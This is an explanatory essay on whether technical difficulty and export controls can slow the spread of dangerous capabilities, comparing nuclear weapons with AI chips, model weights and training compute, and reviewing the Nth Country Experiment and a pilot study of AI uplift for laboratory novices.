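# Technical difficulty as a barrier to the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

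## What it means to rely on technical difficulty

A dangerous technology can remain rare because most people do not want it or because they cannot build it. Non-proliferation policy, the effort to keep such technologies from spreading, uses alliances, treaties and the threat of sanctions to reduce the desire for them, and export controls, secrecy and visa checks to make them harder to build. This second group of measures relies on the belief that some capabilities are so difficult to build that most of those who want them will fail, give up, or take so long that others have time to respond. Governments have relied on this belief for nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Since October 2022, the United States has relied on a version of it for artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting sales to China of the chips that companies use to train the most capable models.

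Relying on technical difficulty means believing that a dangerous capability will stay with a few actors because it is hard to build, and that export controls can keep it hard to build. Either belief could be true without the other. A weapon might be so hard to build that export controls add nothing, or controls might slow the spread of something that is only moderately hard to build. A technical barrier is anything that makes a capability hard to build, and a follower is any state, company or group that tries to obtain a capability someone else already has.

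Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grantmaking programme on nuclear weapons, argues in the magazine Asterisk that the forecasters were wrong partly because they took the barriers to be technical when they were political. He says the great majority of states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. Export controls were among the disadvantages they weighed, so the technical and political explanations overlap. The number of nuclear states therefore doesn't show how high the technical barrier is.

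### The treaties and control bodies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire weapons. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 191 states have joined (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Iran remains a member, although in November 2026 the clerical assembly that chooses its Supreme Leader asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) conducts inspections to check compliance with the treaty.

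The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of exporting countries and began meeting in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device. It keeps a list of equipment made specially for nuclear use and, since 1992, a second list of dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. According to the group's account of itself, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its guidelines have no legal force of their own, and each member decides on export licences under national law.

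CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its 17 members dissolved it in March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, 33 states founded it in 1996 as CoCom's successor, and it covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It is looser than CoCom. The Arms Control Association describes it as a voluntary regime, now with 42 members, that targets no particular bloc and gives its members no veto.

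The United States controls dual-use goods mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues. Under *Part 730*, the introductory part of the regulations, sending non-public data abroad or briefing a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. The EAR, the NSG, CoCom and Wassenaar are all supply-side controls, meaning that they restrict access to materials, equipment or knowledge but do not address the desire for the capability.

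### Five sources of difficulty

In *Examining intangible controls*, a report from King's College London, Stewart (2016) observes that a producer of any item must bring together equipment, materials and information. He divides the information into explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy, such as a blueprint, a scientific paper or source code. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice, as an apprentice does over years, and cannot learn from documents alone. Even a producer who has all of these usually has to work towards the finished item through rounds of improvement. That work takes an organisation, so Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a bomb programme needs, along with physicists and fissile material.

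| Source of difficulty | In a fission weapon programme | In an AI programme | Main levers of a supplier government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Designs, manuals, physics papers | Papers, source code | Secrecy; licences for unpublished data |
| Tacit knowledge | Experience of making the machines work | Experience of large training runs | Visa vetting; limits on technical assistance |
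| Materials | Uranium, plutonium | Training data | Export licences and inspection for nuclear materials; few for data |
| Equipment | Enrichment plants, reactors | Chips, data centres | Export licences |
| Organisation | A state programme that lasts for years | A company able to build and run large clusters | Almost none |

Intuition misleads most often on the knowledge rows. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, argues that most of the explicit knowledge for a nuclear programme is already available, and that tacit knowledge distinguishes the programmes that succeed. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article in *International Security*, draws on the former American and Soviet programmes to make a similar case for biology, against the common belief that weapons knowledge passes easily from one group to another. But a persistent team can sometimes acquire tacit knowledge unaided. In the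 Physics Today example, a centrifuge team that lacked one small piece of workshop practice found it by trial and error, after losing a number of machines and probably some weeks.

Stewart's example of much slower progress is Chinese production of carbon fibre, a strong, light material with military uses. Chinese firms invested heavily and legally bought foreign equipment, took over foreign companies and hired outside consultants. By 2016 they had still mastered only the most common industrial grades at any significant scale. The specialists Stewart interviewed said the difficulty lay in bringing everything together, for which the firms had found no shortcut.

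A government that wants to preserve these difficulties can control materials and equipment much more easily than explicit knowledge, since officials can require a licence and customs officers can open a container. Export rules generally exempt published information and basic research, partly because nobody can recall a document once it is public. Stewart would still control weapon designs closely, arguing that even an incomplete design helps someone who already has skilled staff.

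Tacit knowledge moves with people, so controls on it apply to people. Britain screens many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects before issuing them student visas, and its list of research subjects already included artificial intelligence in 2016. The American rule on briefing foreign nationals serves the same purpose, and some countries forbid their citizens to give technical help that they know a weapons programme will use. Stewart judges that export controls, as they stood, were poorly suited to controlling tacit knowledge, because knowledge does not leave a country the way a machine does. A supplier can withhold a machine tool from another government, but not the organisational ability to run a large project.

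### From ore to bomb

A fission weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either starts with uranium ore, which mills turn into a concentrate called yellowcake. An enrichment plant can then raise the proportion of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, until the uranium is usable in a weapon. Alternatively, a reactor can produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from the spent fuel. The last steps are designing and assembling the weapon.

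Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. Each additional bomb needs more of this material, so a weapons programme has to repeat the step and cannot simply copy the first bomb. Later bombs are easier to make because the plant already exists. Wood and his co-authors calculate that an enrichment plant large enough to fuel a single commercial power reactor could make the uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

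Anyone who has the drawings for a nuclear weapon can copy them for the price of paper. But the drawings supply neither the fissile material nor the skill to work it, so the recipient still faces the expensive part of building the weapon.

### From chip factory to running model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI supply chain in which a single company makes the large majority of the most advanced chips. These chips are a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can make and that followers cannot easily replace. Tens of thousands of them work together in a data centre, drawing tens of megawatts of power. In early 2024, a large data centre of this kind cost up to several billion dollars.

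The next step is the training run, in which the chips process a huge body of data over and over, adjusting the numbers inside the model until it performs well. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called the training compute. The trained model is a file of these numbers, called the model weights. Its owner can load the file onto other chips and run as many copies as those chips will support.

Every step up to the end of training is expensive. Copying the resulting file costs almost nothing, and every copy works as well as the original, but each running copy occupies hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimated that, in early 2024, running a single copy of a frontier model took perhaps a few dozen chips, while a service in heavy demand needed thousands. Most AI computing already went into running finished models, which Amazon's cloud business estimated at 90 percent of its workload. A follower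 who obtains the weights can therefore use the capability immediately on a small scale, but needs a great deal of hardware to use it on a large scale.

A theft or leak therefore helps the recipient more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Someone who steals a bomb design still faces the most expensive step, whereas someone who obtains stolen or published model weights can skip the most expensive step in AI, which is training. Sastry and colleagues judge that a person with moderate skill in machine learning could use such weights to bypass the computing requirements of training altogether, and they consider this a serious limit on any comparison of chips with uranium.

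### Why computing hardware is a mixed case

Chips most resemble the goods that export controls were designed for, out of all the inputs to AI. They are physical objects that officials can count and customs can stop at a border. Economists would call them rival goods because while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power. Whoever holds the chip can also deny others access, if necessary by unplugging it.

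A chip's output, however, is computation, which can be sent over a network, whereas enriched uranium from a foreign plant would have to be shipped across a border. A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in a third country. For years, American controls largely did not cover this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, but it largely reversed that position for advanced AI chips in November 2026.

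Rented hardware can still be controlled, because the operator of a data centre can refuse a customer or cut one off. This makes the operator, rather than customs officers, responsible for finding out who the customer really is. But cutting off a customer prevents only future computing, and a customer who has already finished a training run and downloaded the weights keeps them.

Algorithms and weights lack the physical properties that make chips easier to regulate. People can copy them perfectly, including to servers abroad, and the original holder still has them. Companies can keep them secret, and leading developers have published less about their methods over time. But this secrecy depends on each company's security, and a single failure can end it permanently.

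### Delaying a follower and stopping one

The lag is the time between the first developer having a capability and a given follower having it. A barrier may only lengthen the lag, or it may prevent the follower from ever getting the capability, if only by delaying it until it gives up. Advocates of export controls often switch between claims of delay and prevention without saying so, although the two require different evidence. A follower without the capability today may be blocked, may be halfway there, or may never have tried. Stewart's carbon fibre firms still lacked the capability in 2016, which is good evidence that purchases alone gave them no quick route to it, but not evidence about whether they would get it later.

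Forecasters have badly misjudged how long dangerous technologies take to spread. In a 1949 report, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. It tested one within months of the report. The analysts had overestimated the technical barrier. Forecasters in the early 1960s, who expected many states to acquire nuclear weapons, overestimated how much states wanted them.

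The nuclear record suggests that barriers delay a determined state more than they prevent it from getting nuclear weapons. North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa all built them despite modest means. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that controls raised the expense, time and risk of building a bomb. That can still be enough to stop a government that is only half committed. Delay also leaves time for other influences, such as diplomacy. Libya bought centrifuge technology on the black market, but Britain and the United States persuaded it to dismantle its programme before it had a weapon.

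The IAEA's inspections follow the same logic. Wood and colleagues explain that the inspections are meant to detect a diversion early enough for governments to intervene, not to prevent it. A delay is therefore worth very little if it is shorter than the time governments need to respond. This is why the gas centrifuge troubled Wood and colleagues so much. A country can quickly turn a civilian centrifuge plant to weapons use, and a secret plant is hard to find.

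In AI, the barrier also falls without any effort by the developers who are behind. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so a capability that only a few rich developers can afford at first comes within reach of poorer ones. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that controls on computing may influence "not whether but *when*" others get a capability. On that view, the case for a control depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses it to prepare.

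## Arguments and models of how difficulty delays spread

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Physics, rather than any government's decision, makes fissile material hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, also realises how easy this is. Bostrom then considers what Szilard and the American government could have done about it.

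Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." If they had been easy to make, secrecy would have failed, because Szilard could have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but Bostrom thinks it would have found the political support only after explosions in several cities.

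Whether technical difficulty is an adequate barrier depends on how much harm a single success can do. Bostrom compares two cases in which a team of five people with moderate skills needs a year to build a weapon. If the result is one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be a much greater threat than it is now. If the result is a biological agent that can kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one willing team anywhere in the world would be enough to end it.

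Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology remains to be discovered, but adds that nobody has good grounds for confidence that there is none. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), is less worried. He says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, as many people in technology claim. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons have been through history. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also thinks extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy, because stronger government has extreme risks too.

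Sandberg's data are evidence against a steady trend towards easier destruction. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's worry about a single discovery, because the historical record would look the same until somebody made such a discovery.

Another objection is that if nuclear explosions were so easy, one would have happened by accident long ago. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, answers that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas people who understand the physics know where to look. He also calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Since energy was such a small part of the expense, it is at least conceivable that the physics could have allowed a cheaper route.

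The outcome also depended on what governments did, not only on luck. Robichaud recounts in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Of the eight, China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built some and gave them up, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The United States and the Soviet Union had foreseen the same spread and worked together on what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit, but they relied on inspectors being able to account for uranium, which is scarce and which every bomb needs. Inspectors could not have done the same if bombs could be made from glass and batteries.

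If nuclear weapons were hard to build partly by luck, governments cannot count on the next dangerous technology being equally hard. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would also need dates, because difficulty changes over time. McNamara expected nuclear weapons to get cheaper, and the cost of a given AI capability falls much faster than he expected theirs to fall.

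### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this fall in cost. A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware price performance, which they write f_h, turns the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into performance, *p*. Together:

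p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something developers can measure directly, such as how often a model misclassifies an image. A capability is what the model can do in the world, and it may appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold. Both improve as engineers make better chips and researchers find better methods.

This improvement lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The improvement also raises the performance that a given budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect. The same advance in chips or methods therefore lets poorer developers reach what was recently the frontier and lets the richest developer push the frontier further.

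Pilz and colleagues describe how a "Capability X" spreads across three kinds of developer. The developer with the most compute reaches it first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the leader is far ahead, so a follower can acquire every capability the leader has today without ever catching up.

Whether the leader's advantage protects anyone depends on the danger. In stock trading, a slightly better model may take most of the profit, so a follower's model is worth little. A model that helps someone attack a computer network is dangerous unless somebody uses a better one for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biological agents, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for one designed with a weaker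 model.

The leader's advantage can also disappear. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute hardly helps. In other cases performance keeps rising but the gains stop being useful, as when a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a fixed list of commands. Pilz and colleagues call both cases performance ceilings. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and the followers gradually catch up. If the capability is dangerous, the leader then has no better model to use in defending against it, although it may still be able to run more copies.

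### A formula for the lag

The access effect leads to a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose the first developer spends C to create a capability, and the cost of reproducing it falls by a factor g every year. After t years it costs C/g^t. A follower who can spend B can afford it once that cost has fallen to B. Solving for t gives

lag = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

in years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

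If a capability cost $1 billion to create and a follower has $10 million, C/B is 100. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. With the lowest estimate, g is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2, so the lag is ln(100)/ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years.

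If an export control makes the same training run ten times as expensive for the follower, perhaps because it has to use inferior chips or pay smugglers, the cost has to fall by a further factor of ten. That adds ln(10)/ln(g) years, or about 1.6, to the delay.

| Follower's budget | Lag with no control | Lag if a control raises the follower's cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
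| $10 million | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| $1 million | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |

The control adds the same 1.6 years in every row, because neither C nor B appears in the extra term. Each follower waits as long as one with a tenth of its money would without the control. A control that raised the cost a hundredfold would add only 3.2 years, and a government would have to raise the cost more than a millionfold to add ten years.

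The answer also depends heavily on g. With Barnett's highest estimate of algorithmic progress, g is 84, so the original lag shrinks to about a year and the control adds only six months. Estimates vary so widely that the same control could look valuable or nearly pointless.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers have equal access to better chips and methods, then explain why this assumption often fails. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread more through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. A follower who got every improvement in chips but none in algorithms would have a g of 1.4 and, in the example, a lag of nearly 14 years. No real follower is cut off so completely, since researchers outside the leading companies also make discoveries. A follower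 who got the better algorithms but could not buy better chips would have a g of 3 and a lag of 4.2 years. Slowing a follower's progress can therefore matter more than raising its costs once, particularly when the follower starts far behind.

The formula also holds budgets constant. If the follower doubled its spending every year, the lag in the example would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 years. Leaders' budgets grow too, and Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' compute investment between 2013 and 2021. If the leader's next capability cost $10 billion, a follower that still had $10 million would wait 4.8 years for it.

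Money may not be the only obstacle. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs need talented researchers and that a big compute budget does not guarantee a powerful model. Stewart's carbon fibre firms had plenty of money and still fell short. The formula leaves out the time a follower needs to learn the work, so it underestimates the lag for an inexperienced one.

The formula can also greatly overestimate the lag, because it assumes that each follower trains its own model. A developer that sells access over the internet lets customers use a capability they could not afford to create, though the developer can still refuse or monitor them. Anyone who obtains published or stolen weights has the capability that same day.

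### How far chips resemble uranium

To lengthen the lag, a government has to make compute scarcer or more expensive for the follower. Supporters of chip controls often cite uranium as a precedent. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training a model, since either process can have a harmless or a dangerous result.

The parallel between chips and uranium is not exact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips process the data used in training, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The difference matters in practice because chips, unlike the uranium in a bomb, can be reused to train another model.

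Uranium is easier to detect than chips because it is radioactive, and inspectors rely on matching its emissions to its known properties. Chips give off nothing that would reveal them at a port. Large groups of chips are easier to find because they need a lot of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what it is running.

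Officials can measure both uranium, by weight and enrichment, and chips, by number, speed, memory and the rate at which they exchange data. The uranium measurements translate fairly directly into danger. Analysts use a country's enrichment capacity to work out its breakout time, the least time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can reliably make a similar calculation for chips, because better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given AI capability, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. A limit on chips that is strict this year may therefore be lax in three years.

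Unwanted users can be kept from chips about as effectively as from uranium, and the holder of the chips can even cut off a hacker's access once someone notices the intrusion. The supply of chips is also more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. A few governments could therefore control the chip supply with less outside cooperation than nuclear controls need, as long as no competitor appears.

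Civilian use is easier to separate from military use for uranium than for AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two and that AI has nothing similar. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, so the United States can supply nuclear fuel to countries that agree to forgo both. The line is less secure than this suggests, because a country can quickly convert a civilian centrifuge plant to military use. Still, an inspector can measure whether uranium is above or below a certain enrichment, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government can at least restrict them and leave almost all other computing alone.

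The last difference is that chips go out of date and uranium effectively does not. The price performance of chips doubles every two years, so a stock that nobody can replenish soon falls behind what others are buying. This helps a government that wants to keep a rival away from the frontier. It helps much less in keeping a fixed capability out of reach, because better algorithms let the same chips train better models every year.

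The comparison is strongest for states that want large numbers of new chips. It is weaker for a capability that a small group could misuse, because the number of chips such a group needs falls each year, and the group may need none if somebody publishes the weights. Sastry and colleagues also caution against expecting a ready-made system. The nuclear controls took decades to build, mostly in response to crises, and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

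### The argument over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists will spread widely and make it much easier for a rogue group to cause a catastrophe. Deterrence restrains states but has little effect on such groups, so the three want to keep the capability away from them altogether.

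Three months later, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, argued against the whole comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but in their view chips do not, because smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

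Hendrycks and colleagues treat smuggling as a failure of enforcement, and would respond with licences, inspections and chips that can report their location. Hendrycks gave a better answer to the Daily Caller News Foundation, saying that the nonproliferation part of their proposal was not meant to restrict other superpowers and that the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it. This answers much of the objection, because a terrorist group cannot build its own chip industry, even though China may be able to.

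Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons are unusual in being all or nothing. A state with one crude bomb is in a completely different position from a state with none, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, like engines or electricity. AI is also useful for almost everything, so strict controls would sacrifice more than nuclear controls did. This argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but less so for the particular capabilities that worry Hendrycks and his co-authors, since at some point a model either does or does not give a small group the means to kill a great many people. Pilz and colleagues' Capability X is all or nothing in this way.

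The spread of open-weight models is the most serious problem for the nonproliferation case. Horowitz and Kahn point out that if these models are only slightly behind the best and are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, states have far less reason to accumulate controlled chips. This applies even more strongly to rogue groups, which were never going to train a frontier model themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want to secure weights as well as chips, which is right in principle. But controls on weights require the cooperation of every capable developer in every country, and the concentration of the chip supply doesn't help to secure it.

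The two sides disagree less about delay than they seem to. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and say the policy question is how to use that time. They object to the belief that controls can stop the spread of AI completely.

Helen Toner replies to Hendrycks and his co-authors in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts much of their account of the danger but thinks a serious attempt at nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She prefers resilience, meaning that society prepares to withstand misuse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across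 society. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may later have to resort to nonproliferation anyway, in a more onerous and less effective form.

The main weakness of resilience is that attack may be much easier than defence, as Pilz and colleagues fear for biology. Resilience also takes time to build. If chip controls delay a dangerous capability by a year or two, governments could use that time to strengthen their defences, so the two policies are less opposed than they appear in the debate.

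### Before and after a model exists

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in August 2026 that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Governments can therefore prevent a dangerous model from being trained by watching a fairly small number of very large data centres. Once the model exists, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

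The developer also cannot easily undo the training. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save the model repeatedly. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Nuclear disarmament is easier to check, because inspectors can account for the uranium, as they could when South Africa gave up its bombs.

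Barnett therefore thinks that an agreement to restrain AI should apply to training. States would prohibit training runs above a compute limit, move large chip clusters into data centres that other states could monitor, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. People could keep using existing models. Barnett is most concerned about a model that can do AI research, because anyone running it could improve AI methods without a large training run and so lower the barrier for everyone else.

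The contrast between training and running reflects how developers build AI today, and Barnett accepts that it may fade. Some models do better when they run for longer. If a model were dangerous only when it used a huge amount of compute for each answer, it would need a large data centre even after training, and governments could still control it there. On the training side, researchers are learning to spread one run over many small, distant clusters, and better algorithms reduce the compute a run needs. If a single consumer GPU could one day train a dangerous model, controls on chips would no longer work at any stage.

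A limit on training also has to take effect before anyone knows what the model can do, since developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities. Governments would have to act when control is easiest but the evidence of danger is weakest, and if they were wrong they would give up real benefits for nothing. Barnett therefore recommends that governments prepare now by tracking chips, fitting new ones with location checks and keeping the supply chain concentrated. These steps would not halt AI development, but they would let governments restrain training later if they judged it necessary.

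## Experiments with capable newcomers

A few research groups have tried to directly observe the learning that the lag formula leaves out. They give newcomers the published knowledge, and lately an AI model as well, and see how far the newcomers get. The organisers usually provide the money, materials and equipment, so that they can study knowledge separately from everything else a follower needs. If the newcomers succeed, a lack of knowledge would not have stopped them, but they might still have failed without the money, materials or other support.

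### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to write about the "Nth country problem", since any of several states might come next. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, began a secret experiment to find out how far such a state could get using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has posted the main records, although government reviewers removed most of the technical content.

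*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the experiment's rules. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The explosive had to be powerful enough that having a few would give a small country significant influence in its foreign relations.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working on the problem half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had earned physics doctorates in 1964, but none had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden knew so little about the subject that he tried to mention everything he did know in his job interview, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't seem to mind how little that was.

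The three could read anything unclassified and could ask the laboratory for calculations or for the results of imaginary experiments. All exchanges were in writing, because the organisers feared that an expert's facial expression might reveal something. The committee that replied volunteered nothing. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), Frank compares the committee to a New Englander who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the driver is heading the wrong way.

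The work took three person-years, spread over two and a half years, and the designers spent almost half of that time writing it up. They repeatedly thought they were a month or two from finishing. They submitted their final report in December 1966. Nobody built anything, but in April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which its staff told the designers how the device would have performed.

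The designers considered their design credible even without a real test. The laboratory called the experiment a success, and a State Department announcement described the design as workable. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) objects in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the published parts of the 1967 report never show that anyone except the designers expected the device to work as planned. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design with better computer codes got different numbers and thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. He also notes that Frank's remark about Hiroshima is vague and that a journalist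 reported it decades later.

The 1969 report, which became public after Wellerstein wrote, answers part of his objection. In it, Frank tells officials that the experiment's success is unclassified, so the laboratory evidently believed the design would work. But the reviewers' calculations are still secret, so no outsider can check how well the design would have worked. The experiment is good evidence that three newcomers could get most of the way to a crude design by 1966, but weaker evidence that they could have known, without help, that they had succeeded.

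### What the physicists did not have to do

The organisers told the three to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the problem. An appendix to the 1967 report gives estimates for some of the work left out. A reactor and the plants needed to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million (well over $500 million today). Running them would cost about $10 million a year, including wages for several hundred people. A separate complex to make the weapons would need another 400 staff. The appendix gives no estimate of how long any of this would take to build.

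The three designers together did less work than those 400 people would do in a week. This comparison understates the design work a little because it leaves out the laboratory staff who ran the designers' calculations, but design was clearly a very small part of the labour. The experiment therefore supports the view that fissile material, not explicit knowledge, was the main technical barrier to a first bomb. Selden seems to have agreed, since he said long afterwards that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources.

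The participants were also unusual. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A poor country might have struggled to find such people or to spare them from other work. The three also had Livermore's computers, and they already knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's physicists had not known when they started.

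In other respects the experiment made the task harder than it would have been for a real government. The three could not discuss their ideas with other specialists, and Frank thought they missed the criticism a larger group would have provided. They also passed over a design they could have finished much sooner, partly because they found the alternative more interesting. The Livermore reviewers said a government might care more about quick results.

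The experiment had only one team and no comparison group, so it shows that success was possible but not how likely it was. It also cannot separate the contribution of the published literature from that of the designers' ability to use it. Dobson and Selden said afterwards that a major part of the problem had been finding the right questions. A well-trained physicist has a big advantage in finding them, and beginners face the same difficulty when they try to learn from an AI model.

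### Novices in the laboratory

The Livermore physicists worked only on paper. Two American research groups have since used safe tasks to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help beginners do laboratory work. They chose biology because much of it requires only ordinary equipment, so skill may make up more of the barrier than it does for nuclear weapons.

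*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a routine task lasting about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

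Even if the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show how well a beginner would do alone. The researchers called it a pilot study and did not claim to have measured the size of the effect.

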